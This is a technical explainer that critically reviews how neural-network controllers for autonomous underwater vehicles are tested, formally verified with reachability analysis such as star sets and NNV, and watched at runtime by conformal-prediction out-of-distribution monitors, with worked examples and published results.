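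In the April paper, Hartsell and colleagues say they judged each network partly on how well the vehicle kept its distance from the pipe and whether the pipe stayed in view throughout. They also plot the distance over time for one run. But the only figure they published for each network's performance in the moving vehicle was its heading error. The team may have had evidence that acceptable headings made the vehicle safe, but readers can't check it.

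That step would be harder on a real seabed. *Model Based Assurance for Autonomous Vehicles*, a student report by Alif from the same institute, lists currents, rocks, shoals of fish and uneven ground where sand covers the pipe among the difficulties a pipe-following vehicle faces. A vehicle that loses the pipe under sand keeps moving in its last recorded direction, and if the pipe bends where it is buried, the vehicle may never find it again.

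Alif also describes a recovery procedure, part of which was still in development. If the vehicle hasn't found the pipe within 30 seconds, it returns to where it lost the pipe and searches in widening circles. None of the four components in the 2019 controller did this, and the study couldn't have shown the need for it because nothing in the simulation ever covered the pipe.

In their 2020 workflow paper, Hartsell and colleagues moved to a harder version of the task, with sonar images and obstacles in the vehicle's path. They evaluated the steering network by how the whole vehicle performed across several scenarios, which is more relevant to a safety argument than the network's agreement with a teacher. But the paper is about automating that process, and its only performance results are the sonar network's loss values, with no count of collisions or lost pipes.

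## What could neural network verification prove about the vehicle?

A test run shows what a network does with the images it receives during that run. Formal verification tries to prove something about every input in a chosen set, including inputs nobody has tried. Vanderbilt's 2020 underwater proof concerns a vehicle that uses sonar to steer around a box. It shows that a simplified model of the vehicle stays more than two metres from the box's centre in three of four encounters. The proof does not cover the camera network that followed the pipe.

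### Following a set of inputs through the layers

The proof uses reachability analysis. An engineer chooses a set of inputs *X* and a set of outputs *U* that must never occur. A program then calculates the reachable set *Y*, which contains every output the network can produce from *X*. If *Y* and *U* do not overlap, the network is safe for every input in *X*.

Because *X* normally contains infinitely many points, the program has to describe the whole set with a manageable list of numbers, rather than run each point through the network. It then works out how each layer changes that description, using the output set of one layer as the input set of the next.

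Vanderbilt's verification group mostly uses star sets for this. In the definition that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, give, a star set contains all points of the form

*x* = *c* + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + … + αₘ*v*ₘ, where *P*α ≤ *q*

Each point in the set is reached from *c* by moving along the vectors *v*, and each α is the distance moved along its vector. The inequality *P*α ≤ *q* stands for a list of linear limits on the α's, such as α₁ ≤ 1 or α₁ + α₂ ≤ 3.

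A typical layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights *W* and adds a vector *b*. This is easy with a star set, because *Wx* + *b* = (*Wc* + *b*) + α₁*Wv*₁ + … + αₘ*Wv*ₘ. The program transforms the anchor *c* and the directions *v*₁, …, *v*ₘ but does not change the limits on the α's.

The layer then applies an activation function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. ReLU can bend the set, and a single star set can't represent a bent shape. Most of the computation in verification goes to handling these bends.

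### An example by hand

Suppose a tiny steering network has one input, *x*, the horizontal position of the pipe in the picture, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right. It has two ReLU neurons and one output, *y*, which sets how sharply the vehicle turns right:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 0.5)
- *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The requirement is that *y* never exceeds 0.6, whatever the pipe's position. The input set is a star with anchor 0, one direction of length 1 and the limits −1 ≤ α ≤ 1, so *x* equals α.

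1. The first neuron receives α, which can be negative or positive, so the program splits the star in two. In star A, α runs from −1 to 0 and *h*₁ is 0. In star B, α runs from 0 to 1 and *h*₁ is α.
2. The second neuron receives α − 0.5. In star A this is always negative, so *h*₂ is 0 and no split is necessary. In star B it runs from −0.5 to 0.5, so the program splits B at α = 0.5. Below the split *h*₂ is 0, and above it *h*₂ is α − 0.5.
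3. The output is 0 throughout star A. In the lower half of B it is α, which runs from 0 to 0.5. In the upper half it is α − (α − 0.5), which is always 0.5.

The reachable set therefore runs from 0 to 0.5, and the requirement holds for every position of the pipe. The set is exact, meaning the network can produce every output in it and no others.

The two neurons produced three stars. In the worst case, each neuron whose input range crosses zero doubles the number, so 30 such neurons could produce more than a billion. To avoid this, a program can keep a single star and replace each bend with a triangle that contains it. If a neuron's input *z* runs from *l* to *u*, with zero somewhere between, the triangle consists of all values of *h* that satisfy

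*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z* and *h* ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

In the example, the last limit becomes *h*₁ ≤ (α + 1)/2 for the first neuron and *h*₂ ≤ (α + 1)/4 for the second. The largest output these limits allow is 0.75, at α = 0.5, where *h*₁ can be as high as 0.75 and *h*₂ as low as 0. The smallest is −0.25, at α = 0.

The new range, −0.25 to 0.75, is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every true output and some that the network can't produce. Because the range extends beyond 0.6, the program can no longer prove the requirement, although the network meets it. The program would still have proved a looser requirement of 0.8 without splitting.

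An over-approximate method can therefore prove that a network is safe, but an overlap with the unsafe set doesn't prove that the network is unsafe. In that case, the result is "unknown" unless someone finds an input that causes a violation.

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) measured the trade-off between speed and precision on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. For one safety property, the exact star method took 1,371 seconds and found 42 networks safe and 3 unsafe. The over-approximate star method took 52 seconds, proved 29 safe and left 16 undecided. A method based on zonotopes, a simpler kind of set, took 3 seconds and proved only 2 safe. Exact analysis also yields the complete set of inputs that cause a violation, which is useful to an engineer fixing the network.

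### Ten minutes for an invisible disturbance

An ImageStar is a star set whose anchor and directions are images. If *c* is a frame from the vehicle's camera and *v*₁ is an image whose pixels all have the value 1, varying α₁ brightens or darkens the whole frame evenly, producing infinitely many images with one variable. Letting every pixel vary independently requires one direction for each pixel value, or 150,528 directions for the image classifier VGG-16.

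Karsai reports a robustness proof for VGG-16. The disturbance came from the fast gradient sign method, an attack that nudges each pixel in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. The set contained the images

disturbed image = original image + *a* × noise

with *a* no greater than 2 × 10⁻⁸. On one processor core, the program took 518 seconds to calculate the reachable set, which consisted of 8 ImageStars, and 56 seconds to check it. After 574 seconds in all, it had proved that the classification didn't change.

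The disturbance is extremely small. The slides don't give the scale of the pixels or the noise, but this attack usually produces noise of +1 or −1 at each pixel. The largest change is then one fifty-millionth of the step between neighbouring brightness levels if brightness runs from 0 to 255, or about one two-hundred-thousandth of a step if it runs from 0 to 1. A camera that stores brightness as whole numbers would round away either change.

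The set is also narrow because only *a* varies, so the images lie on a line running in one direction from the original. The run shows that the calculation can handle a very large network, which was an achievement in 2020, but it gives almost no information about how well the network would perform in silt or poor light.

### From a network to a moving vehicle

A proof about one output doesn't establish that a vehicle is safe, because each command changes what the controller receives next. NNV, the group's verification tool, also handles this closed loop. NNV is written in MATLAB, and it treats the vehicle as two parts: a controller, which may be a neural network, and a plant, the control engineer's word for the physical system under control. The analysis alternates between them:

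1. The engineer specifies a set of starting states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. NNV calculates the set of readings that the controller could receive from those states.
3. It pushes this set through the network to get the set of possible commands.
4. It applies the commands to a mathematical model of the plant to get the set of possible next states.
5. It checks the new states against the unsafe set and returns to step 2, for *k* control periods in all.

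A result of "safe" applies only to those *k* periods. The vehicle could still hit something in the period after.

Star sets suit this procedure because the states and the commands depend on the same α's, so the analysis keeps track of which command belongs to which state. Without that connection, the analysis would have to consider a hard right turn from every position, even those where the network would always turn left.

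Splitting is a bigger problem here than in a single network, because every star that leaves the controller in one period can split again in the next. NNV can avoid this by enclosing all the stars in one box, the interval hull, at each step. This keeps the analysis fast, but the corners of the box may contain states the vehicle can't reach, and the analysis carries these into the next period.

Tran and colleagues tried the procedure on a simulated car whose neural network controls its distance from a car in front. For 5 seconds after the front car suddenly brakes, the network has to maintain a gap of 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel. They analysed six ranges for the front car's initial speed, each 1 m/s wide. Using a linear model of the two cars, they found that the network was safe in the three ranges from 27 to 30 m/s and unsafe in the three from 24 to 27 m/s.

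Tran and colleagues then added a small friction term to the model, and the network was unsafe in all six ranges, including three previously proven safe. Most engineers would consider this change to the plant model minor, since at 30 m/s the term reduces a car's acceleration by only about 0.045 m/s², compared with braking of 5 m/s². Tran and colleagues call the result surprising and attribute it to the network's training, which used the linear model. Friction may not be the whole cause, because one model also moves in steps of 0.1 seconds and the other continuously.

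### The underwater case study

Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, applied closed-loop analysis to an underwater vehicle that must avoid a stationary obstacle. The vehicle ran in the same UUV Simulator as the 2019 pipe follower. It is 2 metres long and travels at about 1.5 m/s. It stays at a constant depth, so the analysis is two-dimensional.

The network under test takes as input the distance to the obstacle and the closest point of approach, which is how near the vehicle will come to the obstacle on its present course. The vehicle derives both from its sonar. The network has two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that penalised unnecessary turns in open water and close passes when an obstacle lay ahead.

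The team concluded that reachability analysis of the full simulated vehicle was intractable, so they built a substitute that they call the Verifiable Model:

| Part | In the simulator | In the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle sensing | Forward-looking and side-scan sonar | A network with 7 hidden layers of 10 neurons |
| Controller | The trained network | The same network |
| Conversion of its outputs to heading change and speed | A highly nonlinear function | A network with 50 hidden neurons |
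| Low-level control and vehicle motion | A PID controller and nonlinear dynamics | One linear model with 8 state variables |

Only the controller is the same in the linear model and the simulated vehicle. The team built the linear model by recording the simulated vehicle during varied manoeuvres and fitting the equations to the recordings.

The safety property requires the vehicle to stay more than 2 metres from the centre of the obstacle, a box with 1-metre edges. The team analysed the three networks exactly at each one-second step and then enclosed the resulting vehicle states in a single box, so the overall results are over-approximate. The analysis stopped when the vehicle had cleared the obstacle or when its reachable set touched the unsafe zone.

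They tried four scenarios. The starting distances and the third column below follow from the coordinates and headings in the paper.

| Scenario | Distance to obstacle at start (m) | Closest distance if the vehicle never turned (m) | Time analysed (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor correction | 23.8 | 8.2 | 24 | Safe |
| 2. Immediate correction | 48.9 | 0.4 | 30 | Safe |
| 3. Late encounter | 16.9 | 3.6 | 11 | Inconclusive |
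| 4. New path | 30.9 | 3.7 | 29 | Safe |

Scenario 2 is the most informative because it is the only one in which holding its heading would have made the vehicle break the 2-metre rule. The proof shows that the network turned the model vehicle away in time. In scenarios 1 and 4, the network only had to avoid steering into the box.

Scenario 3 is harder to interpret. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe the vehicle as heading towards the obstacle, and the reachable set touched the unsafe zone at the eleventh step. Yet by their coordinates, a straight course would have missed the centre of the box by 3.6 metres. Either the model vehicle drifted or turned towards the box, or the boxes enclosing the reachable set had grown too large to be useful. When NNV's developers found such overlaps in the cruise-control study, they simulated 1,000 random starting points to look for a real violation. Manzanas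 Lopez and colleagues report no such search, and they correctly call the result inconclusive.

In scenario 4, the vehicle stayed at least 12 metres from the obstacle. The team notes that such a wide detour could be undesirable and attributes it to the design of the reward. For a vehicle inspecting a pipe, the detour could be a failure because it might well take the pipe out of view. The proof covers avoiding the box but not continuing the inspection.

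The paper doesn't report how long the verification took to run. The 24 and 30 seconds are the periods of mission time over which the proof holds, so they don't support the team's description of the method as efficient and scalable.

### How far the proof carries over

Each proof starts from a very small set of states. The team took one estimated starting state for each scenario and let each of its eight variables vary by 0.0001 in either direction. The variables have no direct physical meaning, so this range can't be converted to centimetres or degrees, but each set amounts to one encounter with a little tolerance. Larger starting sets would cover more real encounters, but would require more splits and produce looser boxes.

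Manzanas Lopez and colleagues argue that the scenarios apply to any encounter with the same distance and closest point of approach, because the controller uses only those two numbers. The controller's next command would be the same in each such encounter, but the vehicle's response also depends on its current motion. A vehicle already swinging to the left will follow a different path from one travelling straight.

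The difference between the substitute and the simulator is a more serious problem. In a validation run with the same commands, the linear model's position differed from the simulated vehicle's by about 0.6 metres on average. This error should be compared with the safety margin, although the team considers it small for a 2-metre vehicle. If the vehicle's position refers to the middle of its hull, its nose is 1 metre further forward, and a corner of the box is 0.71 metres from the box's centre. When the vehicle is exactly 2 metres from the box's centre and points straight at a corner, its nose is therefore 0.29 metres from the box, about half the model's average error.

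That is the worst orientation, and a vehicle passing side-on has more room. The 12 metres of clearance in scenario 4 is also ample for an error of 0.6 metres. The text gives no clearance for scenarios 1 and 2. In all four scenarios, the vehicle's actual trajectory stayed inside the calculated reachable sets, which is encouraging, but four trajectories can't establish a limit on the error. To extend the proof to the simulator, the team would have needed to establish such a limit and enlarge every reachable set by it.

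A smaller gap remains because the analysis checks the vehicle's position only at one-second steps, and the vehicle moves about 1.5 metres between checks. If it travelled in a straight line between two points on the edge of the unsafe circle, it could pass about 0.15 metres inside the circle without the analysis detecting it.

The two substitute networks raise the same problem as the linear model, and the paper gives no error figures for either network. The sensing network also calculates its outputs from the obstacle's known position, so the proof does not cover noise, false echoes or boxes the sonar fails to detect.

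The case study is still useful because it addresses whether a network's commands keep the whole vehicle at a safe distance, a question the 2019 pipe tests left open. It also uses the same controller network that ran in the simulator. But a different network followed the pipe from camera images, and the team left pipe following to future work. The vehicle in the case study is also much larger than the BlueROV2 used in the later thruster study. The paper doesn't connect its network to DARPA's underwater demonstration with Northrop Grumman, so the proof isn't evidence about that vehicle either.

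### Checking the next few seconds

An engineer can also run reachability analysis on the vehicle itself and recalculate as it moves. The analysis then has to cover only the next few seconds from the current state, instead of every situation the vehicle might meet. Karsai describes a version that leaves the neural network out of the calculation altogether:

1. The network produces a command in the usual way.
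2. A checking program assumes that this command stays fixed for a short time and calculates every state the vehicle could reach.
3. If that set doesn't touch an obstacle, the vehicle carries out the command.
4. If it does, a simpler safety controller takes over.

This arrangement is called a Simplex architecture. The size of the network does not affect the checking program, and nobody has to define a set of images. The statistical monitors in the same project estimate whether an input resembles the training data. The result of the reachability check instead depends on whether the resulting command is dangerous, so an unfamiliar image that leads to a harmless command would pass.

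The calculation has to finish before the vehicle needs the answer, so the program encloses the states in boxes, which are quick to process. It also uses an anytime algorithm, which gives a usable answer whenever it is stopped, and a tighter one if it runs longer. The code is plain C without dynamic memory allocation or recursion, which make running time and memory use hard to predict on a small computer.

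The team demonstrated the method on an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale model racing car. A neural network used camera images to choose among a few steering angles while the car drove at a fixed speed. If the reachable set touched an obstacle, the fallback controller took over. The slides illustrate the method but give no count of interventions, false alarms or collisions.

The guarantee assumes that the vehicle moves as the plant model predicts. For the car, the program used a standard bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as one. A model for an underwater vehicle would have to include currents. If it left out a current of 0.5 m/s, the check could approve a command that put the vehicle 2.5 metres outside the reachable set after 5 seconds. Engineers can allow for this by adding a range of possible currents to the model, but this enlarges the reachable set, so the fallback controller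 takes over more often.

The check also relies on the sonar to locate obstacles, so any sonar error carries over into its result. The safety controller must also still have room to act when it takes over, which is a demanding condition for the fin-steered ECA A9 because it loses steering as it slows down.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

NNV is still in active development. Its entry in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a method based on conformal prediction, which offers only probabilistic guarantees. The method runs the network on sampled inputs and uses the results to calculate a region that should contain the output with a stated probability, rather than following a set of inputs through the layers. It works on networks of any design, including those too large for exact analysis, but the result is closer to a well-designed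 test campaign than to a proof because it depends on how the engineer drew the samples.

Tumlin and colleagues describe the newest version, NNV3, which adds star sets for video and for uncertain weights. Uncertain weights matter because engineers often round a network's weights to fit a vehicle's small computer, so the deployed network differs slightly from the one they tested. Using a network that recognises handwritten digits, Tumlin and colleagues let the weights of one layer vary by as much as rounding to 8 bits could change them. NNV3 proved that the classification stayed safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. NNV3 doesn't yet model the integer arithmetic that such small computers often use.

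VNN-COMP gives a rough measure of how NNV compares with its rivals. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' (2026) *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, NNV finished fifth of 13 tools in the main track:

| Tool | Place | Score | Problems solved, of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,991 |
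| n2v | 8 | 984.5 | 1,677 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led at the University of Illinois. It runs mainly on graphics processors and calculates linear bounds on each neuron, splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. n2v, which placed eighth, is Vanderbilt's successor to NNV, rewritten in Python so that users don't need a MATLAB licence.

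Neither Vanderbilt tool appears in the competition's list of tools that gave incorrect results. This may matter more than rank for safety work, because an engineer can follow up on an "unknown" result but has no reason to question a false "safe" one.

These results cover networks on their own. Most of the competition's problems concern a network's output for a given set of inputs, so a high score doesn't show that a tool can follow a vehicle through 30 control periods.

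### The set of all pictures of a pipe

The main difficulty with the camera network is stating what it should do, and faster tools don't solve that. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the vehicle turns right whenever the pipe is near the right edge of the picture. The input set is then every possible image with a pipe near its right edge, whether the pipe is rusty, clean, half-buried or in shadow. In the two-neuron example, one number gave the pipe's position, but a camera image has 377,856 pixels, and nobody knows how to write this set as a list of limits on them.

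Researchers often prove something easier, that small changes to a particular image don't change the output much. The property in the VGG-16 run is of this kind. Proving it doesn't show that the original output was correct, so a network can have this property and still steer the wrong way. It also doesn't cover most of what happens at sea, because a slight turn of the vehicle changes nearly every pixel at once.

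Another approach is to calculate how the image changes when the camera moves. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe does this with detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms. For each pixel, the specification gives the lowest and highest values that occur as the camera moves forward or turns slightly. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance the underwater vehicle covers in about 7 millionths of a second. The specification is also too broad. It includes many images that no camera position could produce, because it lets each pixel vary independently within its limits.

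A generative network can provide a more compact description. Another of the competition's benchmarks concerns an aircraft that steers along a taxiway using camera images. It joins an image generator to the steering network, so the combined network takes only four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two that control the appearance of the scene. An engineer can then set limits on position and heading directly. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce images of a pipe under sand, neither a successful nor a failed proof will show how the network handles that case.

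In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend changing the system's design instead. They observe that safety requirements concern objects and the spatial relationships between them, while a perception network works with pixels. They propose dividing the system at that boundary, so that perception produces an explicit description of the scene, including how uncertain it is, and formal verification applies to the parts that use the description.

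The underwater obstacle avoider already had a simple form of this division, because its controller received a distance and a closest point of approach instead of raw sonar data. A pipe follower could have a similar design, with a network that estimates the pipe's position and angle and a small controller that turns them into a heading. Engineers could then verify the controller for a range of positions and angles. They would still need separate evidence of how large the perception network's errors can be, and the proof would have to allow for errors of that size at every step.

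## How does a monitor decide that a learned component cannot be trusted?

An assurance monitor measures how unusual each new input is and raises an alarm if almost none of the familiar inputs were as unusual. It doesn't require a definition of a pipe or a model of the vehicle's motion, so engineers can use it with a camera network that verification tools can't handle. However, its guarantee is statistical and much narrower than a proof.

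Vanderbilt's monitors use inductive conformal prediction, a method that works with almost any measure of unusualness. Karsai lists its steps, which for a classifier are as follows:

1. Engineers split the labelled data into a proper training set and a calibration set.
2. They train the network on the proper training set only.
3. They choose a nonconformity function, which scores how poorly an example and its label fit the training data, and use it to score every calibration example.
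4. When a new input arrives, the monitor scores it the same way. Nobody knows the true label yet, so the monitor calculates one score for each possible label.
5. For each label, the monitor calculates a p-value, which is the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as the new score.

The calibration examples have to be separate from the training examples because a network usually fits the examples it was trained on better than new ones. If training examples were used for calibration, their scores would be too low, and ordinary new inputs would seem strange by comparison.

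A p-value of 0.02 means that 2% of the calibration examples were at least as unusual. If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration data, its true label gets a p-value that low only about 2% of the time. Engineers can therefore choose a limit ε and have the monitor list every label whose p-value exceeds it. This list, called the prediction set, omits the true label with probability at most ε.

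Two numbers summarise the p-values. Credibility is the p-value of the class the network predicted, and confidence is one minus the largest p-value among the other classes. The thruster-fault monitor in *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* reports both for each diagnosis.

### Ten scores and three classes

Suppose a network classifies the pipe as left of the vehicle, ahead of it or to its right. Inside the network, each image becomes a point, and the training images of each class form a cluster. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, tested several nonconformity functions, including this one:

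score = distance to the centre of the label's own cluster ÷ distance to the nearest other centre

In this example, the ten calibration scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4. Three new images arrive, and the network classifies each as "left" because the "left" centre is the closest. The three numbers in each cell of the middle columns are for left, ahead and right.

| Image | Distances | Scores | p-values | Credibility | Confidence |
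|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe clearly on the left | 2, 5, 8 | 0.40, 2.50, 4.00 | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Pipe between left and ahead | 4, 5, 9 | 0.80, 1.25, 2.25 | 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Cloud of silt | 20, 21, 22 | 0.95, 1.05, 1.10 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the first row, seven of the ten calibration scores are at least 0.40, so the p-value for "left" is 0.7. The second and third images have the same confidence, although one shows a pipe and the other shows nothing useful. Only their credibility differs, so a monitor needs both numbers.

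With ε at 0.2, the prediction sets for the first two images contain only "left", and the set for the silt is empty. With ε at 0.05, the sets contain one, two and three labels. Boursinos and Koutsoukos use the size of the set as the monitor's output. A single label counts as a confident prediction, and several labels lead to a rejection and a request for human help. An empty set means no label is plausible, perhaps because the input is out of distribution.

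Ten calibration scores are too few. A new input from the same source has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, which gives it a p-value of 0. Even with ε at 0.05, the monitor would wrongly flag about 9% of such inputs. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by adding 1 to both the top and the bottom of the fraction used to calculate the p-value. With thousands of calibration examples, the correction hardly matters.

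### Combining many frames

A monitor that raised an alarm at every small p-value would be unusable. With ε at 0.01 and 20 camera images a second, it would raise a false alarm about every five seconds. Vanderbilt's monitors therefore combine many p-values using a martingale, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. The power martingale starts at 1, and each new p-value multiplies it by

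*e* *p*^(*e* − 1)

where *e* is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. With *e* = 0.5, the factor is 0.5 ÷ √*p*. A p-value of 0.04 therefore multiplies the martingale by 2.5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

The game is fair because the factor averages exactly 1 when the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar inputs. The martingale is therefore unlikely to grow large unless small p-values keep arriving. By Ville's inequality, if the p-values are independent and evenly spread, the chance that the martingale ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitor runs. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a current software package, gives the example of a threshold of 100, which limits the probability of a false alarm to at most 1% over the whole stream. Six p-values of 0.04 in a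 row would raise the martingale from 1 to 244 and trigger the alarm.

The simple version responds slowly if trouble starts after many ordinary frames. Three quarters of ordinary p-values are above 0.25 and shrink the martingale, so after 100 ordinary frames it is typically around 4 billionths. It then takes about 27 p-values of 0.04 to reach 100, instead of the six needed at the start. After an hour of ordinary frames at 20 a second, reaching 100 would take more than 12 minutes of such p-values.

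In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) avoid the problem by calculating a new martingale at every step from a small number of p-values. They also average over all values of *e* from 0 to 1, so nobody has to choose a value. The Python package instead mixes martingales with different starting times.

### Why the team stopped using nearest neighbours

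A simple nonconformity function is the average distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours in the training set. But the monitor has to store the training set and search it for every frame. Distance between raw images is also a poor measure of similarity when the camera moves.

Boursinos and Koutsoukos measured how much time and memory a nearest-neighbour monitor needed on photographs of traffic signs. With raw pixels, it took 81.1 milliseconds per image and used 836 MB of memory. When they replaced each image with the 128 numbers that the classifier's second-to-last layer calculates from it, the monitor took 6.9 milliseconds and used 71.5 MB, and it gave far more useful prediction sets.

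A classifier's training separates the classes, but it doesn't ensure that distances inside the network reflect similarity. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction*, therefore trained networks for distance directly. One type is a Siamese network, which consists of two identical copies that process a pair of examples. If *d* is the distance between the two outputs, the training loss is

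- *d* for two examples of the same class
- max(0, *m* − *d*) for two examples of different classes

Training pulls examples of the same class together and pushes examples of different classes apart until the distance between them is at least *m*. (The published formula has the two cases reversed, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) Each class then forms a compact cluster, so a monitor can store one centre per class instead of thousands of examples.

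None of this suits the pipe follower directly, because its network outputs a heading and has no classes. It needs a score for the image alone. An autoencoder can provide one. This network compresses an image to a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them, usually with larger errors for unfamiliar images. Karsai's slides describe plain autoencoders as "not robust" in the team's experiments, so Cai and Koutsoukos used two other designs:

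- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image to a probability distribution. The monitor draws several samples from the distribution, reconstructs an image from each, and gets several p-values for one frame.
- A deep one-class network, or deep SVDD (support vector data description), learns to map all training images close to one central point. The score is the squared distance from that point, so the monitor gets one p-value per frame and combines those of the last *N* frames.

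### Results on traffic signs and a wall-following robot

Boursinos and Koutsoukos tested their 2020 monitor on two public data sets. One has 26,640 photographs of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The other has 5,456 sets of readings from the 24 ultrasound sensors of a robot that follows a wall by choosing among four actions. They set aside 10% of each data set for testing and divided the rest 80/20 between training and calibration. The table gives results for the nearest-neighbour measure with ε at 0.01.

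| Data | Input to the measure | Errors | Inputs with several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Features from the network | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Traffic signs | Raw pixels | 0% | 100% |
| Wall-following robot | Features from the network | 0.9% | 63% |
| Wall-following robot | Raw sensor readings | 0.7% | 72.2% |

The error rates stay near or below 1%, as the theory predicts. The number of rejections depends on the classifier, since a monitor can turn a weak classifier's mistakes into requests for help but can't make it more accurate. The traffic-sign network was right on 96.5% of test images and rarely produced several labels, but the robot's network was right only 86.8% of the time, and most of its readings led to a rejection. Raising ε to 0.14 removed the robot's multiple-label sets but increased errors to 16.5%.

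The limit ε applies to the error rate across all inputs, so the rate among accepted inputs can be higher. With the nearest-centre measure, 0.9% of the robot's prediction sets were wrong, and 93.9% contained several labels. That leaves at most 6.1% with a single label, which the monitor would accept. If all the errors were in that group, about 15% of the accepted actions would have been wrong. Boursinos and Koutsoukos don't break the errors down this way, so the real figure could be much lower.

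All the test inputs came from the same data sets as the training inputs. The study therefore provides no evidence that prediction sets become empty in unfamiliar conditions, and reports no detection delays.

### Results on rain and painted lines

Cai and Koutsoukos tested unfamiliar conditions using a simulated car with an emergency braking system. One neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a second controlled the brakes. The training images had rain levels between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. The rain changed only the images and did not make the road slippery.

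The team used 8,160 images for training and 2,040 for calibration, then ran 200 braking episodes. The rain stayed at or below 20 in 108 of them and rose above 20 during the other 92. In one episode that they describe in detail, the distance error, normally about half a metre, grew to almost 11 metres, and the car crashed.

| Monitor | p-values combined | False alarms (of 108) | Missed (of 92) | Average delay (s) | Run time per frame (ms) |
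|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 37.4 |
| VAE | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 75.2 |
| One-class network | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | 2.2 |
| One-class network | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 2.2 |
| One-class network, lower threshold | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 2.2 |

The one-class network is the better design here. It responded faster than the VAE and ran in less time than the distance network it was monitoring, which took 3.9 milliseconds. The VAE with 20 samples took 75 milliseconds, longer than the 50 milliseconds between camera images, yet Cai and Koutsoukos describe both methods as fast enough for real time. These times were measured on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and an underwater vehicle would carry a much smaller computer.

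The perfect scores should be read with some caution. Cai and Koutsoukos chose the alarm thresholds by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, and they mention no separate episodes for that search. If they used the same 200 episodes, the results are somewhat optimistic. Even with zero false alarms in 108 episodes, the true rate could be up to 2.7% per episode, at 95% confidence. The one ordinary episode they illustrate lasts seven seconds, so 108 like it amount to less than 13 minutes of driving. That makes it hard to rule out a false alarm every five minutes, and an underwater mission can last many hours.

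In a second test, the team simulated 105 attacks in which black lines painted on the road mislead a self-driving network. The monitors detected all 105, but only 69 caused a crash. In the other 36, the monitors responded to an unfamiliar but harmless input. Cai and Koutsoukos point out that an unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily cause a large error. They report no drives without painted lines in this test, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from it.

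Kaur and colleagues later tested the VAE monitor on a different set of simulated drives, and it did much worse. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar clip gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect monitor scores 100% and guessing scores 50%.

| Condition | VAE monitor | CODiT |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 52.0% | 99.7% |
| Snow | 53.2% | 96.7% |
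| Night | 50.9% | 98.9% |

Kaur and colleagues designed CODiT, so they had an interest in the outcome, and they didn't test the one-class network. The fog and darkness in their clips also increased gradually, so some clips they counted as unfamiliar may have been only slightly unfamiliar. Still, scores this close to chance suggest that perfect detection of rain doesn't carry over to other conditions without further work.

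The VAE monitor also did poorly when the camera froze and kept sending the same image, because it examines each frame separately and a frozen frame looks normal. This would be dangerous for a pipe follower, because the network would keep computing the same heading while the vehicle moved away from the pipe. CODiT instead examines clips of 16 frames. It trains a network to recognise whether a clip is reversed, shuffled or sped up, and uses the network's errors as the nonconformity score.

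These studies report no comparable figures for the pipe follower's own monitor. Karsai's slides show an example with moments labelled "Pipe Visibility Lost", but they don't include counts of alarms or misses.

### A limit on false alarms only

The conformal guarantee holds for any nonconformity function, even one that gives every image a random score. A monitor using that function would produce evenly spread p-values and its false-alarm rate would match the guarantee, but it would miss almost every cloud of silt. How many dangers a monitor detects depends on how well its score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and engineers can learn that only by testing.

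Karsai lists three possible causes of an alarm: a rare example of a familiar condition, a new condition, or training data that were not independent and identically distributed. The vehicle may need a different response to each, but the p-value doesn't show which one caused the alarm.

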